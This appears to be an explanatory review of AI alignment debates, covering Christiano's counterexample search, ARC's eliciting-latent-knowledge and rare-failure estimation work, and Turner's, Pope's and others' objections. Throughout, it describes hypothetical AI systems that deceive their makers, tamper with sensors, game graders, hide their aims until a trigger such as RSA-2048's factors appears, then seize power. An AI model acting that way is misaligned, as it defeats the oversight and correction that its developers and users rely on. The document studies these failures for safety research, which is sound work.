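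The disagreement is about this starting point. The comparison with rockets supports a low figure, since a rocket's many parts have to work together under extreme conditions. Pope thinks neural networks are far more forgiving, and the record he cites is relevant evidence. But that record mostly concerns whether systems learned to perform their tasks, which is easier to check than whether they will remain safe in untested circumstances.

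Defenders also reply that good surprises elsewhere cannot make up for an irreversible disaster, regardless of how often surprises are bad. An unexpectedly good result makes a project cheaper or quicker, whereas such a disaster ends the chance to learn from it. This is a strong reason for caution in proportion to the irreversible harm at stake, but it does not show which of two untried proposals is more likely to cause that harm.

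### The charge that nothing could refute it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their case from evidence. The three are founders of the AI company Mechanize and say that critics expect its work to destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems and has passed some of the tests, not for proof from a superintelligence that does not exist yet.

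Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fits any observation. When an AI behaves badly, the book's supporters take this as a sign of alien motives. When it behaves well, they reply that training would make it seem friendly whatever its motives were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives are compatible with sharing food, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence. They add that the failures Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, look human rather than alien.

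The charge has most force against a confident prediction that advanced AI will kill everyone. The argument from unknown unknowns is more modest and partly testable. It implies that researchers will keep finding important failures they had not listed. One way to check, used in Betley's survey, is to ask experts to rate possible results before they learn which are real. If experts regularly foresaw the failures that later turned up, the argument would lose much of its support. But the survey covered a single failure, chosen because it had surprised its discoverers, so it is not enough to estimate how often experts foresee failures.

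Nobody can test the claim about irreversible failures in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before systems are powerful enough to kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test ideas only in the first period, but that those ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle stage in which the systems, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and people can observe problems and correct them. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed those problems over successive versions.

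A defender can accept the middle stage and ask what people will learn from it. Corrections work if serious failures appear while systems are still weak enough to correct. Schmidhuber's AI would give no warning if it could not yet build the encrypting device. Neither would a system that behaved well only until it was sure of winning, although that example assumes the AI is already misaligned and hiding it. Barnett and colleagues can point to a good record of past corrections, but that record comes from systems whose failures people survived. It cannot show that corrections will arrive in time once a system can do irreversible harm. On that point, the optimistic forecast is as hard to test in advance as the pessimistic one, so neither side has reason to be very confident.

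The argument survives only as a claim that the evidence required should depend on whether people could detect and reverse a failure. Where they can, as they did with emergent misalignment, an incomplete list of possible failures is a reason to keep watching and to keep the means of repair. Where they could not reverse a failure, designers have reason to demand wide safety margins, barriers that do not share a weakness, and designs that stay safe under fewer assumptions. To reject a particular proposal, a critic still has to describe a plausible failure or identify an assumption that the proposal's safety depends on but that nobody has good evidence for.

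This leaves open how wide the margins should be. In the 1860s, the railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a safety factor of 2 for materials under tension, and engineers have since written detailed systems of such factors into their standards. They can measure the load on a beam and the load at which it breaks. Alignment researchers have no agreed way to measure how much optimization a safety method will face or how much it can withstand.

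## Searching for counterexamples as a research method

Without such measurements, a researcher can still test a proposal on paper by trying to break it. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI, then trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives its makers and resists correction. He calls that outcome egregious misalignment. If he finds such a story, he revises or replaces the algorithm and starts again. He also rejects an algorithm if it would be uncompetitive, meaning much more costly or less capable than an unsafe alternative.

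The loop can end well in two ways. Christiano may find a precise algorithm that he cannot break, which people should then build and test. Or he may combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment could be impossible or what extra assumptions would make it possible.

### Three turns of the loop

Christiano starts with training on human ratings, which he rejects because a capable AI could produce results that only look good. The obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. In his next failure story, an AI learns from huge amounts of video to predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The assistants cannot break this learning into pieces small enough to check, so people still cannot tell whether a plan involves hacking the cameras.

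His third candidate, imitative generalization, searches for a description of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the video well. He imagines an AI that describes the world entirely in atoms and predicts its data without connecting the atoms to the things people care about. This story is inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But the same problem arises if the AI uses a simpler description that is still alien to people, so he goes back to looking for a better algorithm.

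Christiano also tests each failure story by adding details until he finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that the rest could be filled in. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how he decides that a story is good enough, Christiano replied that he has "a pretty low bar" because he treats a story as plausible until proven implausible.

Shah then offered a failure story that seems to fit any proposal, in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and the rule fails in that circumstance. Christiano wanted to know what the rule was and why it would lead the model to kill people, but he agreed that deciding how much detail to demand takes discretion. Shah liked the method but still doubted that he could apply it.

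### Reasons for working this way

Christiano looks for algorithms that work in the worst case mainly because most alignment techniques depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as the networks grow. An algorithm that works in the worst case would not depend on those facts. He also expects faster progress, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it behaves in practice. And he can use very simple imaginary cases, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too.

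In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50 per cent chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment. Part of his optimism came from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he thinks people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He also thought there might be a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed together.

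These are estimates of whether the research will succeed, and readers can infer little from them about how likely a catastrophe is. The difference caused some confusion. Christiano had originally called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people should be able to avoid whatever the empirical facts. Yudkowsky objected that such misalignment was the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He feared that newcomers would think it happened only if somebody added unusual code.

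Christiano changed the wording and explained what he meant with an example from software, in which opening a malicious zip file makes a computer record everything its owner types and send it to a stranger. This may be the default for carelessly written software, but it is so far from what anyone wants that programmers should be able to rule it out, no matter how compression works.

Another commenter compared AI to bridges: most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet newly finished bridges almost always stand. Someone replied that this relies on at least one person knowing how to sketch a bridge that stays up, and nobody can do that for AI. Christiano also distinguished AI from bridges. If someone asked him whether a bridge could stand even in the worst case, his first reaction would be "why would that be possible?" Software that searches for ways to kill its user seemed different to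 him because it suggests an avoidable design mistake.

Yudkowsky's original objection also used a software comparison. He likened egregious misalignment to a buffer overflow, a classic security bug, except that nobody can yet show in detail how code that avoids it would work. He and Christiano agreed that no solution existed yet. Christiano's analogy explains why he expects one, but it is an intuition, and it is weaker for a trained network than for a program whose instructions somebody wrote. Christiano also said that they disagreed about the danger mostly because he thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that improvised measures would work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

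### One round: the diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the loop of proposals and counterexamples as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research group.

In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos the model rates highly. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so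 that it keeps showing a diamond.

The predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an added component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault, so people can tell what is happening. Training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers as people. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow.

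The breaker now describes a test case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities, but use different variables. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The builder wants a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into the human ones to get the answer. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

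| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video undetectably | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they get the same training score. If people mislabel a few cases, the simulator even scores better, because it copies their mistakes. The breaker wins the round even if the builder objects that no real network reasons with a tidy Bayes net, because the rules allow a test case that is consistent and physically possible.

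In the next round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated the fooled observers would now get some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It catches every trick a person could think of, but misses one that exploits physics no human understands.

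ARC also ran a public contest for proposals. One class of entries relied on human simulators being easy to adapt to related tasks, such as predicting how uncertain people would be. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to the whole class, a human simulator with deliberately scrambled workings that would answer just as before but be very hard to adapt to anything else.

These counterexamples show that a reporter could give good answers in training without being honest, but not that training would actually produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious which reporter training would produce.

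The researchers hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Other researchers, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), later published a general result of the second kind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may learn to give answers that its evaluators would accept as true, which match its own beliefs throughout training but differ from them later. The theorem does not establish how often such training would fail, and it does not apply to strategies that examine how a model reaches its answers.

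### Estimating failures too rare to observe

ARC was already pursuing such strategies. One of its aims is low probability estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines this as estimating how often a model's output will have some property when random sampling would almost never find an example.

Suppose developers test a model on 10,000 random inputs. If it fails catastrophically on one input in 100,000, they have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the rate is one in a trillion, they will almost certainly see none. Over a billion uses, though, the first model would fail about 10,000 times and the second probably never. A good estimate of the failure rate would distinguish the two. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate, even if they hadn't found an input that causes the failure.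 Ordinary adversarial training requires them to find such an input first.

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare word or word fragment as their next output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's scores for its possible outputs and extends it to events too rare to have appeared. Both methods beat random sampling, but importance sampling did better, which was discouraging for ARC because its ideas lay behind activation extrapolation. However, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no triggering input for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gives an estimate of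 zero.

### Why Matolcsi came to doubt the agenda

David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, then published three posts about the obstacles he saw. ARC recommended them to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind at once. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. All three coincide about eight times in a trillion prompts if they are independent, but twice in 10,000, or 25 million times as often, if they always occur together. The true rate of catastrophe depends on the prompts that people write, so analyzing the model's workings may not reveal it.

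A scheming model could make the problem even harder. Matolcsi recalls an example of Christiano's in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and then launches a coup. The correct factors are astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs that developers can construct, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to train against. ARC acknowledges this and expects to need more sophisticated versions of the method, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

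Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could reliably estimate how often ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". ARC's usual answer was that its estimates need only be as good as what the model "knows". Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand this idea and still could not explain it. If it means extracting a probability that a scheming AI is using in its plans, he argued, ARC again faces the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

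He worried most about which facts an explanation may take for granted. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear in that order in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains why. But if ARC also accepts "this model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, its explanation is useless for detecting deception. An ARC researcher conceded that no realistic application could avoid this question.

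Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes and take only facts about its data for granted. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact of that kind. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it without explanation. This draws a clearer line than Matolcsi had between what needs explaining and what can be assumed, but as Christiano admits, it makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

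### What ARC would have to show

The new agenda has a more testable first step, the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some method of estimating a network's average behaviour from its internal workings does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic if it doesn't rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

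In Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer uses arithmetic to contrast sampling with mechanistic estimation. The task is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 60 of 100 sampled numbers score +1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from zero, because there is reason to expect the scores to balance, and adjusts only for the 100 numbers checked. Its estimate is 20/2^30, or about 0.00000002. Similarly, 100 harmless answers from an AI would count as evidence about only those 100 answers.

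In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) confirmed the conjecture for one simple type of network. Their method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it, tracking averages, correlations and some finer features. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events.

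That is a substantial improvement on the 2024 results, but the networks had random weights and their inputs came from a bell-shaped distribution. Because the networks were untrained, they had none of the learned structure that could conceal deception. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. He says the most neglected part of the agenda is working out what ARC's tools should align a model to. He also cannot say how ARC would detect that a model had produced a good-looking result for the wrong reasons.

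The old counterexamples still influence this work. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A network scrambled in this way would defeat any method that examined only the trained network, so ARC plans to record the network's structure as it forms during training. The search for a worst case changed this design before anyone had built it. Whether this was worthwhile depends on whether training ever produces such networks, and the counterexample is no evidence that it does.

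Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives a 20–30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He therefore thinks that methods which fail his worst-case test will probably be good enough in principle, though developers may still apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He presents ARC's work as a backup plan that should work even if training reliably produces models that seek reward by gaming it.

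The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than an even chance. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. If the project is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

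For a chess-playing network, success would mean predicting how often it wins from a given position with less computation than playing out the games. If the network sometimes played below its ability, the predicted win rate should be lower in those positions. ARC is a long way from this. Christiano says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a public collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone.

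If ARC still cannot beat sampling on small trained networks after a serious attempt, Christiano's second bet will look bad. But that would not vindicate the proposals ARC rejected, since a human simulator would still score as well in training as an honest reporter. Success on paper would also leave some doubt. Christiano hoped at best for persuasive reasoning backed by years in which nobody managed to break the proposal, not for a proof of safety. He thought experiments could still reveal failures nobody had imagined.

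## The objection that the standard comes from the maximizer picture

In ARC's vault example, the AI searches for actions that lead to highly rated videos, and the breaker looks for actions that would get a high rating without deserving it. Alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) thinks the mistake comes earlier, when designers decide to build an AI that searches for high ratings. If he is right, these loopholes are a weakness of that kind of design, and another kind might not need a flawless measure of success.

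### An AI that wants a high grade

Turner set out the argument in three essays, the first with Garrett Baker. In that essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) imagine an AI built to make as many diamonds as possible. Its actor proposes plans, and its grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. Suppose training succeeds completely, so that the actor wants only the highest grade it can get. If a plan that fools the grader scores higher than a plan that makes diamonds, the actor will prefer it. The actor therefore has a reason to look for adversarial inputs, which here are plans that the grader badly overrates.

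The argument concerns what the finished AI is trying to do. Developers can use a grader to give rewards during training without producing an AI that cares about grades. An AI can also rate its options without wanting high ratings for their own sake. Turner and Baker give the example of a person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He would be optimizing for a grader only if his sole aim in life were to find the plan he would rate most fun.

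They doubt that a better grader would help. An AI that chooses among ten actions at each of a hundred steps has 10^100 possible plans, and the grader must not badly overrate any of them. The optimizer's curse does little damage in a short search. Someone choosing among three research projects may pass over the best one because they were grumpy when they considered it, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal. A search through every possible plan, however, would probably end at one that the grader enormously overrates.

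In a follow-up, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner (2022) is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

Choosing a simpler goal doesn't seem to make the grader's job easier. Turner and Baker consider petting dogs, planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing noughts and crosses. In each case, they expect a superintelligent actor choosing among many real-world plans to find one that exploits the grader. They infer that the main obstacle is the actor-grader design, since it causes trouble for simple goals as well as complicated human values.

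A reader offered the counterexample of a grader that gives one point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and zero for everything else. Turner agreed that such a grader is safe because it contains no rule to exploit. He narrowed his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves, which are the plans people would most want from an advanced AI.

Turner and Baker also consider several repairs. Designers could make the grader smarter as the actor improves, on the theory that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. But that may not hold when the actor knows how the grader works and is trying to fool it. Designers could accept any plan above some score, but bad plans may pass too. They could use a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of some starting set of plans, but most of those top plans would have to actually produce diamonds. Turner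 also rejects any scheme that motivates an AI to find plans for which an ELK reporter answers that the diamond is in the room, even if the reporter is honest.

Turner therefore objects to only some uses of worst-case reasoning. He rejects a class of proposals because a capable enough search would find their loopholes, much as Christiano rejects training on human ratings. Christiano looks for a proposal that would survive such a search, while Turner wants an AI that has no reason to look for loopholes.

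### The two children

Turner and Baker explain the alternative with a parable. A boy has been goofing off at school, and his mother can change what he cares about. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she could make him care about working hard and behaving well. Turner and Baker call the boy evaluation-child in the first case and value-child in the second.

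At first, the two behave alike. Evaluation-child imagines how his mother would rate each plan for the day and picks the one she would rate highest. As he gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. He works a little less and spends more time around the gym.

Later he understands his mother's judgment well enough to look for its flaws. He finds that if he wrote a strange series of symbols on a blackboard and tilted his head at 63 degrees, his mental model of her would return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, and from then on his aim has nothing to do with school.

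Value-child becomes just as clever, but he never looks for such tricks because they would not help him work hard. He also thinks about how his values might change as he grows up, and tries to prevent changes that would make him lazier.

The parable shows how differently the two aims can turn out, but it assumes that the mother can install the right values. Turner and Baker admit that neither of her choices is realistic and that a superintelligent value-child might still go wrong for some other reason.

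Turner argues that evaluation-child's problem is worse than having a slightly inaccurate goal. He considers two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, and expects superintelligent versions of both to make diamonds. He does not expect this of an AI that cares about evaluations of diamonds, because it wants diamonds only as a way to get a good evaluation.

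### Values that need not be perfect

In his third essay, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner describes a value as a "shard", something that influences a person's decisions in certain situations. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules, such as grabbing candy on sight or planning to get some when hungry and low on sugar. If one rule disappeared, the person would still like candy. Similarly, two students can both care about school even if one pays slightly more attention to grades and the other to learning.

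Turner thinks it makes little sense to talk of maximizing such a value, because the rules need not score every possible plan. If someone searched for whatever activated the candy rules most strongly, they would probably find something bizarre with little connection to getting candy. But he argues that nothing in a normal person's mind runs this search. The person's values direct their search for plans, and that search does not aim to activate those values as strongly as possible.

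An agent that can think about its own thinking can also protect itself by choosing what to think about. For example, an AI that wants diamonds might be deciding whether to study better ways of making them or to simulate a malicious superintelligence that would try to persuade it to adopt a worthless plan. It can predict that the simulation would lead to fewer diamonds, so it studies production methods instead.

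An agent that picks the best of all possible plans (an operation called argmax) cannot make this choice, because it has to evaluate every plan, including those that would fool it. Turner considers this a bad model of real agents and a wasteful design. Such an agent would spend effort finding deceptive plans and then more effort resisting them, which also violates Arbital's non-adversarial principle.

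Turner gives the example of a morning in value-child's life. Value-child's friends are talking about the video game *Fortnite*, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream in his maths class. He asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away. He never compares all possible mornings or looks for the plan he would rate highest.

Turner also sketched a program for such an agent, though he warned that it left a lot out. It starts with an empty plan, considers five changes at a time, and accepts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. The program still moves towards plans with higher scores. How safe this is depends on which changes it considers and how long it keeps going, so the sketch alone doesn't show that the program differs sharply from one that searches for a high grade.

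Turner anticipated an objection from Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that becoming smarter looks a lot like considering more options, so an AI that improved itself might bring the optimizer's curse back. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds would avoid any improvement that made it delude itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. This answer works only if the AI recognizes the danger in time.

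Turner accepts that value-child could be fooled. A correspondent pointed out that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would cure his distraction, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed, but said that the boy would not be searching for such mistakes. That should make them much rarer, but rarity is less comforting where a single mistake could be fatal, and an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would have many chances to make one.

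In *A shot at the diamond alignment problem*, Turner suggests producing the right values by taking a pretrained model and rewarding it for approaching diamonds. The trainers would sometimes swap the diamond for another object and penalize the AI for approaching that. He argues that the AI could not game this training so early, because it would not yet know about the training process. But if the trainers regularly mistook a good fake for a diamond and rewarded the AI for approaching it, the AI might learn to value both.

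### Getting the benefits of planning

The first essay did not persuade Christiano, who expected people to build planning into powerful AI because it is useful. A system might generate several plans and pick the best, and it might learn to do this without being designed to. He agreed that such systems could end up taking power from people, but knew of no method that could safely replace planning. Advising people not to build systems that search for high-scoring plans would be enough only if planning proved ineffective, or if everyone took the advice and AI systems did not learn to plan by themselves. Otherwise, researchers would still have to work out how to get the benefits of planning safely.

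Turner replied that he objected to an AI optimizing a grader's opinion about diamonds instead of wanting diamonds, and that he had nothing against planning. He admitted that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks, since an agent that acts on its own values would be deadly if those values were bad.

This answers only part of Christiano's question. Turner is right that no real system can examine all of 10^100 plans, so no real system works by choosing the best of them. But even in a much smaller search, a system that scores a million promising plans instead of a few thousand may find a better one, and is also more likely to find one that its scoring rule overrates. A safe method that gave up too much of the benefit of searching more plans would fail Christiano's test of competitiveness.

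Some of Christiano's failure stories do not depend on the maximizer picture either. Training could produce the human simulator in the ELK example without anything searching for a flaw. Value-child could also acquire the wrong values without such a search, and then pursue them competently.

### Diamonds and liemonds

Two commenters, DaemonicSigil and Charles Foster, discussed at length whether an agent would exploit such errors in its own values. They were replying to a forum post called *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* Foster had given feedback on Turner's essays.

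DaemonicSigil first claimed that an agent's own planner will try to break its alignment. In many designs, a learned value function estimates how good a situation is, and a planner looks for actions that lead to the highest estimate. If the value function overrates some situations, the planner will tend to find them. DaemonicSigil exempted language models, arguing that they have no planner and that only their users attack them. That exemption is less clear now that developers train language models to reason through long tasks and act as agents.

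Foster replied that the planner is a tool the agent uses to get what it wants. People rely on planning methods that have worked before rather than evaluating every imaginable plan, and they avoid methods likely to fool them, such as paying someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible.

DaemonicSigil then introduced liemonds, fake diamonds that take far fewer resources to make than real ones and that the AI's imperfect values count as diamonds. The AI considers simulating other superintelligences, researching how to make diamonds, or researching how to make liemonds. As Turner predicts, it rejects the simulation because it might be tricked. It chooses liemonds because it can make many more of them. By its own standards it has made no error, so reflecting on its own thinking does not help.

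Foster asked why the AI would think of making liemonds at all. It might accept one if somebody offered it, but that does not mean it would set out to produce them. Training rewarded it for getting real diamonds, which strengthened habits such as studying geology. When it wants more diamonds, it will look up how people make them or ask in jewellery shops, and the answers will mostly lead to real diamonds. Getting these would strengthen the same habits further.

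DaemonicSigil argued that this underestimated what an intelligent planner can find. Suppose a haystack contains a thousand needles, each a plan for making liemonds. If the AI's habits keep it away from 995 of them, five remain, and an optimizer is good at finding needles. DaemonicSigil also gave the example of a person who cares about saving lives and might decide to help people freeze their heads so that a computer could later run their minds. Nothing in that person's experience rewarded uploading anyone, and the result is a disaster in evolutionary terms, because uploaded people have no genes.

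This is a good example because the person applies a value to a new situation without looking for flaws in their own values, and the result counts as a mistake only by somebody else's standard. Turner's argument that agents avoid fooling themselves does not cover this case. Replying to a similar objection, he said that a difference between an AI's values and its designers' values would not be an optimizer's curse problem. He may be right, but the designers would still have an AI that makes liemonds.

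The two commenters illustrated the distinction with money. Foster had pointed out that trying to make a million dollars is very different from trying to convince oneself that one has made it. DaemonicSigil agreed that an agent that wanted the money would not fool itself, because it could foresee still being poor. But if its values rated counterfeit money as highly as real money, it would be satisfied with counterfeits. Foster answered that forging money takes different steps from earning it, and that training had rewarded the steps for earning it. DaemonicSigil thought that an agent able to consider opening a print shop could also consider printing banknotes. Foster agreed that it could think of the plan, but not that it would particularly want to carry it out.

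### Where the two sides differ

Foster identified the main disagreement as whether an agent generally wants the highest possible score from its value function. He thinks it instead asks its planner for particular things, such as food or a promotion, and high scores are a side effect. DaemonicSigil accepted that a trained agent need not seek reward, but was "a lot less sure" that it would not seek a high score from its value function.

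They then compared specific designs. DaemonicSigil proposed an agent that picks a possible future h with probability proportional to e^(U(h)/T), where U is the agent's score for that future and T is a small number. The lower T is, the more strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose a million ordinary futures score 10, one deceptive future scores 30, and T is 1. The agent will pick the deceptive future about 99.8 per cent of the time. Foster agreed that this agent would need values without exploitable holes, but he did not expect competent agents to work that way.

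Foster expected a real agent to draw a few plans from a generator shaped by past successes and then choose a good one. He compared this to using a program that scores images by how much they resemble a face. He bet that if a generator trained to produce natural-looking images made 10,000 of them, the five with the highest scores would all show faces. An unrestricted search might instead find images that score highly but don't show faces.

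DaemonicSigil replied that a generator protects against only a limited amount of selection, so the protection weakens as the agent searches harder. For example, if the generator produces a fooling image once in a million tries, the agent has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one in 10,000 tries but will almost certainly find one in 10 million.

In the idealized account, training on human ratings only reweights the answers a model could already give, which places it between these two designs. Such training can still favor an answer that fools the raters, but that answer needs a higher score if the starting model was very unlikely to produce it.

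The commenters' views of four designs show how much they agreed on:

| How the agent chooses | DaemonicSigil's view | Foster's view |
|---|---|---|
| It searches ahead for the outcome its value function rates highest | It will look for errors in the value function | It does optimize for the value function's score |
| It picks futures with probability proportional to e^(U/T) | It needs values without exploitable holes | The same, so nobody should plan this way |
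| Ratings from a learned critic have trained it | It will probably exploit the critic's errors | It will not seek out errors that never affected its training |
| Rewards have trained it directly, without a critic | It could still be misaligned, but it learns very slowly | It will pursue what led to reward in training |

They differed most over the third design, in which a critic learns to predict reward and its ratings train an actor to choose actions. DaemonicSigil imagined a critic that overrates blue diamonds. Training would teach the actor to favour blueness, and if the actor later found blue paint, it might paint its diamonds. Foster returned to the example of counterfeit money, arguing that if the actor never produced any in training, the critic could never reward it for doing so, and the actor would not learn to seek counterfeit money.

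Each could be right about their own example. The actor could learn the preference for blue because it affected the ratings during training, but it could not learn the critic's opinion of counterfeit money directly, because that opinion never affected a rating. To reach forgery, the actor would have to consult the critic again after training or reason its way there from something it already valued, as the person who wants to upload minds does. DaemonicSigil expects a capable agent to do this, but the exchange contains no evidence of how often it would happen.

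The two views lead to different predictions about trained systems. On Foster's view, a smarter agent would not necessarily exploit a flaw it never met in training, even if the flaw became easy to reach. It would mostly use its intelligence to get more of what training had taught it to want. On DaemonicSigil's view, agents should exploit flaws more often as they get better at planning, including new flaws. Researchers could test this by giving a critic a known flaw, keeping the flaw out of the actor's reach during training, and then making it reachable for actors of different abilities.

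Such a test would be less informative about systems that keep learning after release, as Foster himself expects powerful agents to do. An agent that never looked for a flaw could still come across one by accident. If its critic then rated the result highly, and nobody corrected the critic, further training could teach the agent to seek that result.

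## The objection that there is no adversary

Turner's argument is about what a finished AI searches for. Quintin Pope, who also thinks of values as shards, makes a separate objection about the process that produces the AI. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that people trying to give an AI good values usually face no intelligent opponent looking for flaws in their methods, so he expects intuitions from computer security to mislead them.

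### A method that works 99 per cent of the time

A security product that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost nothing, because attackers notice which attacks get through and switch to those. By contrast, a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99 per cent of the time should work just as well the next time. Training relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whatever direction improves its score. Gradient descent is not an adversary looking for a way around the method. Pope considers such a method very close to a full solution to alignment.

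The 99 per cent figure is hypothetical, since nobody knows how often any method gives an AI good values. If developers used a method with that success rate in 100 independent trainings, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, even with no adversary. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the method would have to work about 99.99 per cent of the time.

Pope expects that developers could improve on 99 per cent by training several models and having them check one another, or by searching for inputs on which the models disagree. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more of three models are bad is about 3 in 10,000. But if the method rests on a mistaken belief about how networks learn, it may fail in the same way every time, and the models will agree. The 63 per cent figure also assumes independence. If a single unknown fact decided whether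 the method worked, training 100 models would carry the same 1 per cent risk as training one, but if the method failed, all 100 would be bad.

### Fragile people and hostile users

Pope also argues that an AI can have good values without being able to withstand every possible input. Extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion could make any person behave badly, yet nobody concludes that all people have bad values. He thinks the important question is whether a person or an AI steers towards such situations or away from them. People try to avoid being tortured into betraying their principles, and an AI that knew it was vulnerable could also take steps to protect itself. He thinks it is far easier to create an AI with this preference than one immune to all attacks.

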